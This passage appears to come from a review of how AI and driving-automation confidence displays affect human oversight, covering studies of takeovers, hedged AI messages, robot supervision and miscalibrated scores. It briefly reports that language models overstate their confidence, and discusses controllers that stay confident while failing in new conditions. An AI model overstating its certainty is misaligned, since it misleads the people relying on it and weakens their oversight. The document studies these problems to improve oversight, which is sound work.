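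| Person A | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Person B | 56 | 16 | 72 |

If each person follows the aid when it is confident and decides for themselves when it is doubtful, A gets 88 cases right and B gets 92. A is the better judge overall but adds nothing to the aid, because A is no more accurate than the aid in the doubtful cases. B improves the result because B is more accurate than the aid in those cases.

This kind of gain seems uncommon in practice. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. The review also reports that people systematically know too little about their own abilities to delegate well. Person B could therefore miss the gain by trusting their own judgement in the wrong 20 cases.

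The score also has to tell people something they can't easily see for themselves. Price had 100 people choose prescription drug plans with a decision aid. They could agree with its suggestion, disagree, or look at the details of the plans before deciding. Four groups each saw the aid's confidence in a different form (a number, a pie chart, a rating in words or a human-like face), and a fifth did not see it.

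When the aid's confidence matched its reliability, people chose correctly about 71% of the time with a display and about 69% without one. Even people without a display were less inclined to accept advice when the aid's hidden confidence was low, apparently because they could tell from the plans that some suggestions were poor. On a scale from 1 (disagree immediately) to 4 (agree immediately), they averaged 2.2 when the aid's confidence was 25% and 2.9 when it was 75%, compared with 2.1 and 3.2 for the groups with displays. Price mostly analysed the group without a display separately, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to expect a score to help much when people can judge the advice directly.

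### Hedged messages from an AI partner

A hedge is a phrase such as "I'm not sure" that expresses doubt without a number. Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges with 210 people, who judged recorded moves from a puzzle. In the recordings, a person who could see the finished pattern told an AI model, GPT-4.1, which pieces to place. The model could see all 24 pieces but not the pattern. Participants took the instructor's role and chose whether to accept each move, undo it, ask the model to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

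Each participant saw one type of message:

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Original message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

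With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often. A precise description reduced the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without expressing any doubt. Participants had information the model lacked, because they knew which piece the instructions called for, and the description let them compare it with the piece the model had chosen.

No real system could produce the hedges that helped most, because the researchers placed them knowing which moves were wrong. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Every hedged move was therefore wrong, but the participants didn't know this and still accepted 34% of them.

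The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were much less informative. They appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. At the acceptance rates in the table, people shown these hedges would correctly accept a right move or question a wrong one about 54% of the time. People shown only the description would respond correctly 56% of the time, and someone who questioned every move would do so 64% of the time. A poorly placed hedge can make people more doubtful without making them better at finding mistakes.

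The participants' choices had no effect on the recorded game, so they never saw a hedge lead to a successful correction. Seeing this happen might have changed how much attention they paid to later hedges. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of advice more than stated confidence did. The puzzle study also measured only whether people would question a move, not how quickly.

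### Staff planning hospital shifts

Professionals can also misread a display of uncertainty. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants and four registered nurses). The tool forecasts how much care patients will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be absent. One version added a shaded band around each forecast to show the range of likely values, and a button explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

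Many participants still couldn't find the most and least certain days. The researchers scored their answers from 0 to 1, with deductions for days they missed and for days they wrongly included. Participants averaged 0.31 at finding the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, and 0.38 at finding those with the most certain forecasts of care demand. Another version of the tool also showed how the previous month's forecasts had turned out. With that version, the average rose to 0.50 on the absence question but fell to 0.28 on the care demand question, and neither change in the overall score was significant.

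The bands lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. But participants found the days on which they needed to change the shift plan about equally well, scoring 0.96 without the bands and 0.94 with them. This is not surprising, because the tool already highlighted those days in a separate overview, so nobody needed the bands to find them and scores could hardly have been higher.

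The drop in confidence could help if planners usually trust forecasts too much. To find out, researchers would need to include some bad forecasts and see whether planners with the bands questioned more of them than planners without. Speed matters less here than in a cockpit, since hospitals usually prepare shift plans four to ten weeks ahead.

### Does a score change how quickly people decide?

There is little evidence that confidence scores make people decide faster. In Price's experiment, people with a display took less time when the aid's confidence was higher. But the group with no display showed a similar pattern, taking about 31 seconds when the hidden confidence was 25% and 29 seconds when it was 75%. Bad advice probably took longer to deal with whether or not people saw the score. Decision time did not differ significantly between forms of display, such as a face and a number.

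Rollwagen and colleagues measured where people looked during a second task, in which the tool suggested six changes to a shift plan. When each suggestion came with a reason, participants looked at the suggestions for 42 seconds on average instead of 28, and at the schedule for 104 seconds instead of 124. Their total viewing time, which included time spent on a list of rule violations, was about 162 seconds with or without reasons, and they accepted about four and a half of the six suggestions either way. The reasons changed where people looked but did not clearly save or add time. None of the suggestions came with a confidence score, so this result applies only to explanations.

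The time it takes to read a score can outweigh a modest gain in accuracy. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this trade-off with a task in which participants had to search 15 buildings, some containing gunmen, as fast as possible. Searching a building took about seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light armour, but participants in light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. Heavy armour was therefore faster on average when the chance of gunmen was above 20%. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and one version of its display added a bar showing the level of danger.

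Suppose the robot reports no gunmen, and such reports are wrong 10% of the time. Without the bar, the best choice is light armour, which takes five seconds on average, including the expected delay. Now suppose the bar shows a 5% chance of gunmen at four-fifths of these buildings and a 30% chance at the rest. The participant can wear heavy armour at the riskier buildings, which lowers the average to 4.6 seconds. The bar saves 0.4 seconds per building, so it slows the participant down if reading it takes longer than that.

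Akash and colleagues used each person's compliance and response time to estimate their trust and workload, so that the robot could show more or less information as these changed. They report that adjusting the display this way can optimise the joint performance of the person and the robot. Showing the display only when people can use it could save some reading time, but the study adjusted the robot's information as a whole, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the danger bar.

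Prediction sets are another way to show uncertainty, and they may suit urgent decisions better than a percentage. A prediction set lists the options the aid can't rule out. A statistical method called conformal prediction chooses the list so that it contains the right answer at a guaranteed rate, such as 95% of the time. The list gets longer as the aid becomes less certain. Moghaddam and Alipour report that such sets have measurably improved people's decisions, but give no result for speed.

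Unlike a percentage, a set of possible diagnoses can show a person what to try next. A pilot who sees "wing or tail" knows which other diagnosis to consider if the first response fails. This might help the pilot reverse a wrong response sooner, but the pilot would have to read two options instead of one at the start. An experiment like McGuirl and Sarter's could test this by timing the first response and the reversal separately.

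### Supervising robots

A remote robot can help its operator decide whether and when to intervene by reporting how confident it is of completing a task, but inexperienced operators may ignore the report. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Conlon and colleagues in which robots reported their proficiency without taking the operator's expertise into account. This caused problems with trust and performance, especially among novices, who ignored the confidence levels.

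Jiang and colleagues studied how expertise affects when people with no confidence display intervene. They had 27 people supervise a simulated robot that explored four tunnels and eventually got stuck in each one. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by choosing a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced.

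Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced people gave the robot longer to free itself and intervened closer to the point where it got permanently stuck. The groups also intervened at significantly different places on the map. The statistical tests seem to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The study also had only five experienced operators.

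Early intervention wasn't necessarily better in this task. An operator who stepped in at the first hesitation used up their only intervention on a problem that the robot might have solved. Waiting too long left the robot standing still and reduced exploration time, whereas the same delay in a car could cause a crash.

A confidence display could give novices some of the knowledge that experienced operators already have. Someone who has watched the robot for years can tell an ordinary hesitation from a serious problem. If a stuck robot displayed an 80% chance of freeing itself, a novice would have a reason to wait, while an experienced operator might learn little from the figure. But if novices ignore such figures, as they did in the work by Conlon and colleagues, the display won't help them, even though they have the most to gain from it.

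A robot can also ask for help. Moghaddam and Alipour describe robots that use conformal prediction to decide when to ask. For example, a robot might carry on when its prediction set contains one action and ask the operator to choose when it contains several. A novice then doesn't have to interpret a percentage or judge how long to wait. The operator still has to watch for failures the robot doesn't flag.

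## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong?

A controller trained on data can be confident but wrong, especially in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Most of the driving experiments avoided this problem because the researchers scripted the failures and made the displays match them. On a real road, the displayed confidence is only an estimate, usually made by the controller itself.

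### How a learned controller estimates its confidence

The simplest estimate comes from the controller's output. A neural network that labels objects on the road gives each possible label a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels).

If "pedestrian" scores 4.0, "road sign" scores 1.8 and there are no other labels, the network's confidence that it has found a pedestrian is 90%.

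The probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the network has no label for the object, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. The formula doesn't measure whether the training data contained anything similar. An unusual image can even push the scores further apart. If it doubled both scores, to 8.0 and 3.6, the confidence would rise to 99%.

Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. The networks tend to disagree more where training data was sparse. But they usually learn from the same recordings. If these include no pedestrians in dark clothing at night, all the networks may miss such a pedestrian and agree that the road is empty.

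Another method compares the network's internal summary of the current image with summaries of the training images, and lowers the confidence if none is close. This works only if the summary keeps whatever is unusual about the image. When fog hides a stopped lorry, the camera records a smooth grey picture that may closely resemble thousands of pictures of an empty road.

Whichever method they use, engineers can adjust the displayed confidence until it matches the results on test cases. The adjustment is reliable only in conditions like those of the test. Conformal prediction has the same limit, because its guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones the engineers used to set it up.

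Moghaddam and Alipour's 2026 review of 50 works on human–AI collaboration found that methods for estimating a model's uncertainty about its own predictions are much more advanced than methods for handling changes in the environment. The Tesla crashes in fog and glare may reflect that gap. The review also reports that language models rarely express doubt unprompted and strongly overstate their confidence when asked for it. Experiments have linked this overstatement to people relying on the models too much and making more errors.

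### When 90% means 60%

Suppose a controller reports 90% certainty in each of 100 cases under familiar conditions and 100 cases under new ones. As in the earlier control-room example, a needless intervention causes 20 units of harm and a missed failure causes 50, so the operator should intervene when the chance of failure is above 29%.

| | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases marked 90% | 100 | 100 |
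| Controller succeeds | 90 | 60 |
| Controller fails | 10 | 40 |
| Total harm if the operator never intervenes | 500 | 2,000 |
| Total harm if the operator always intervenes | 1,800 | 1,200 |

An operator who believes the display will leave the controller alone in all 200 cases. This is the right choice in familiar conditions, but in new conditions it causes 800 units more harm than intervening every time, even though the operator reasoned correctly from the displayed confidence.

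For a driver with a threshold of 2%, the dangerous errors are at the top of the confidence scale, because the driver would take over at 90% anyway. By the earlier figures, the driver should leave the car alone at 99% and take over at 95%, so an error of four percentage points can reverse the decision.

### Looking away at the wrong moment

In the earlier example about glances, a driver with a display looked at the road half as often in clear air as a driver without one, which cut the chance of seeing a failure in time from 35% to 17.5%. If the car drives into low sun that its training did not cover, and the display keeps showing the same confidence as in clear air, the driver still has only a 17.5% chance of seeing a failure in time, even though failures are now more likely.

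Drivers in Helldin's study could safely spend more time looking away from the road because the seven boxes emptied when the car was in difficulty. If the boxes had stayed full, looking away more would have left these drivers worse off than the control group.

Drivers also relax without a confidence display. Dikmen's University of Waterloo thesis found that Tesla drivers' trust in their cars' automated driving was high and rose with experience. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier research in which drivers with higher trust took longer to take over or did nothing. In its own study, an experimenter in the rear seat acted as the automation. After a couple of hours of driving on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved or braked for a sudden hazard. Doing nothing was reasonable because the car was already responding, but in a silent failure the car does not respond.

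A single failure may not make drivers watchful for long. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) reports two experiments in which trust fell after a malfunction and then recovered as people went on using the car. When the system was more transparent, trust did not fall at all. Steady trust may be sensible if drivers understood the fault and knew when to expect it, but it would be a mistake after a silent failure, which gives them a reason to doubt the display as well as the car.

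### Do people notice that the confidence is wrong?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Each person chose one of three cities, saw an AI system's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The suggestions were right 70% of the time for everyone, but the average stated confidence differed between three groups of 42:

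| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from first to final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too low, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that it was too high. Most thought the confidence was about right, and the three groups trusted the AI about equally. People followed more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more correct advice when it was underconfident.

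A gap of 10 percentage points is hard to detect even for someone who learns the right answer every time. A success rate of 70% over n cases has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), so 10 points equals two standard errors only after about 84 cases. The 30-point gap in the table of familiar and new conditions would take only about 11 cases, but about four of those would be failures, so an operator of a vehicle or a power grid cannot learn about the gap that way.

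Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people. During practice, they told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident, gave them feedback after each photograph, and showed them the AI's overall results. About three-quarters of the people with miscalibrated AI now recognised that its confidence was wrong.

However, their final answers did not improve significantly. They trusted both the confidence figures and the suggestions less, although the suggestions were right as often as before. With the overconfident AI, they followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often. They could have done better by subtracting about 10 points from every figure and continuing to use the suggestions. A designer who knows the size of an error should therefore correct the displayed figure, because people who hear that it is wrong may discount everything else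 the system shows them.

### Drivers with an unreliable display

In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts (2026) tested 20 drivers in a simulator, varying how accurately the display reported the car's confidence. When the displayed confidence matched the car's reliability, drivers made more correct takeover decisions and trusted the car more. With only 20 drivers, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and drivers who make more correct decisions do not necessarily make them sooner. But the result supports the main worry about the experiments with accurate displays, that part of the benefit depends on the accuracy.

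Drivers who receive false notifications, like those in the study by Tijerina and colleagues, can learn to underestimate the chance of trouble when the controller's confidence is low. A controller that is overconfident in new conditions does not notify the driver.

A wrong confidence value can also delay the operator. *Can you rely on me* reports a simulator study in which the car's prediction of a pedestrian's behaviour was uncertain, and 49 participants could decide whether the car should stop or drive on. They took longer to enter their decision when the car showed its pending decision with a confidence value. The delay may have come from reading the decision, the value or both. The delay might be worthwhile if the value helps the driver choose well, but a wrong value takes just as long to read.

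### Showing what the car has detected

Better calibration of object confidence scores cannot reveal an object that the controller has missed. If the controller misses a pedestrian, it has no object to score, and its overall confidence may stay high. If the display outlines the objects the controller has detected, the driver can compare it with the road and see that the pedestrian has no outline.

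Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested such displays in a moving simulator with 48 drivers, who had to supervise the car throughout. The displays appeared over the view of the road. One group of 12 saw labelled outlines around the pedestrians, vehicles and signs the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half at night. The researchers left out numeric confidence scores to avoid overloading the drivers.

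Each driver experienced six failures on a city route, with no alarm or takeover request. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board, and in another, a parked car pulled out into the lane. The outline display omitted the hazard, and the planned path could run through it. Drivers had 8 to 15 seconds from the first visible sign of trouble.

The takeover results cover 218 of the 288 events. Drivers took over in 186 of these (85%), but late, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 15 metres in that time, and would need 18 metres to stop if it braked at five metres per second squared. The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way, and the researchers counted this as a success, so some of the successes might have ended in crashes if the simulation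 had continued.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over or how early they did so. The study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a useful one.

The researchers then divided each display's effect into a part that worked through situation awareness and a remainder. These estimates for taking over, compared with having no display, are in the units of the statistical model, so only their relative sizes mean much:

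| Display | Gain in awareness | Effect through awareness | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Planned path | 0.64 | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

The effects through awareness were all significant, and the remaining effects were not. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped mainly by making drivers more aware of the situation. For the planned path alone, though, the two estimates cancel out, so there is no sign of an overall benefit.

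It is also uncertain whether awareness caused the takeovers. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. A driver who had just stopped for a pedestrian would naturally report more awareness than one who had just hit a pedestrian. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

Even if awareness was the cause, it bought little time. One extra point on the awareness scale went with about 0.16 seconds more lead time. In the simpler comparison between groups, the outlines raised awareness by 0.6 points, which would be worth about a tenth of a second. Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day, and about a second less when something hid the hazard at first. (The paper's discussion describes awareness as higher at night, but its results show that it was 0.25 points lower.)

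The effects on trust are a reason to prefer outlines to the planned path. Trust was significantly higher with the path than with no display, and higher still with the path and outlines together. Outlines alone did not raise it significantly. Drivers with both displays therefore had the most trust in the car during a silent failure, even though they were less aware than drivers with outlines alone. Manhua Wang tested 39 drivers in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* and found that they preferred more information, although it seemed to slow their response to hazards.

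Outlines help only drivers who are watching the road and can see the hazard. When a pedestrian emerges from behind a board, the driver may have only a moment to notice that the pedestrian has no outline. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on silent lane-keeping failures, in which Louw and colleagues found that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

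The outlines in this study were also flawless until a failure, because the researchers added them to recorded drives. A real vision system may briefly lose a parked car or a distant pedestrian and still drive safely. If most missing outlines are harmless, drivers will have little reason to react to one. In the study by Jansen and colleagues, the people who watched real detection errors for three days ended up trusting the system more.

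### Is an imperfect score better than no score?

Supporters of confidence displays can reply that every instrument has errors, and that a rough score still tells a driver more than no score. The earlier example about glances supports them up to a point. With the display, the driver sees in time all of the failures that happen at low confidence and 17.5% of those that happen at high confidence, compared with 35% of all failures without it. The driver therefore sees more failures in time with the display unless more than about 79% of them happen at high confidence, and in the original example only 18% did.

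A controller can pass that test on familiar roads and fail it elsewhere. If its confidence stays high throughout some new condition, every failure there happens while the display shows high confidence, and the driver would be better off without the display. If the condition is rare, calibration averaged over a year of driving would barely show the problem.

The kind of error matters as much as its size. If a score is always 10 points too high, it still ranks risky cases below safe ones, and engineers can correct it with a single adjustment. They need a different correction for each condition when the score is right on clear days but 30 points too high in low sun, and applying the right one requires knowing which condition the car is in. The experiments by Li and colleagues tested something closer to the first kind of error, changing the AI's average confidence while keeping its accuracy the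 same. People still gained much less from the advice.

Nobody in those experiments saw the advice without a confidence figure, so the results can't show whether a wrong figure is worse than none. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compares people who saw an AI's confidence with people who did not. Those who saw it accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, and showing it did not directly improve their performance. People whose confidence in their own answers did not match their correctness relied on the AI wrongly more often, whether or not the AI's confidence matched its correctness. A display can therefore fail because operators misjudge their own ability, even if the controller's confidence is accurate.

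The reply is persuasive for a confidence score that engineers have checked in the conditions where people will use it, but the evidence does not support it elsewhere. In untested conditions, a driver should not treat high confidence as permission to stop watching.

### What an independent check would have to supply

An independent check would have to provide evidence of failure that does not depend on the controller's own perception. A second network that uses the same camera and training data may report high confidence for the same wrong reason. A radar that measures distance to solid objects and a sensor that measures visibility directly both have different weaknesses from a camera.

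Suppose such a check examines the 100 cases in new conditions that the controller marked as 90% certain. It detects 80% of the 40 failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of the 60 successes, and the operator intervenes only when it raises an alarm:

| | Failures detected | Needless interventions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, never intervene | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| No check, always intervene | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
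| Independent check | 32 | 3 | 460 |
| Check that shares the cause of half the failures | 16 | 3 | 1,260 |

In the last row, whatever made the controller fail also made the check fail in half of the cases, so the check detects only 80% of the other 20 failures. Relying on it is then slightly worse than intervening every time. Engineers therefore need to know how often the check works when the controller has already failed. Its accuracy over all driving is a poor measure of this, because most driving is easy for both the controller and the check.

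The check must also warn the operator while there is still time to act, and raise few enough false alarms that the operator keeps responding. If it can detect only that conditions are unfamiliar, there is no sound basis for replacing 90% with 60%. The display could instead remove the number and tell the driver to watch the road. Li and colleagues' participants became too distrustful when they learned that an AI's confidence was wrong. Researchers would therefore have to test whether drivers watch the road when the number disappears or take the wheel needlessly.
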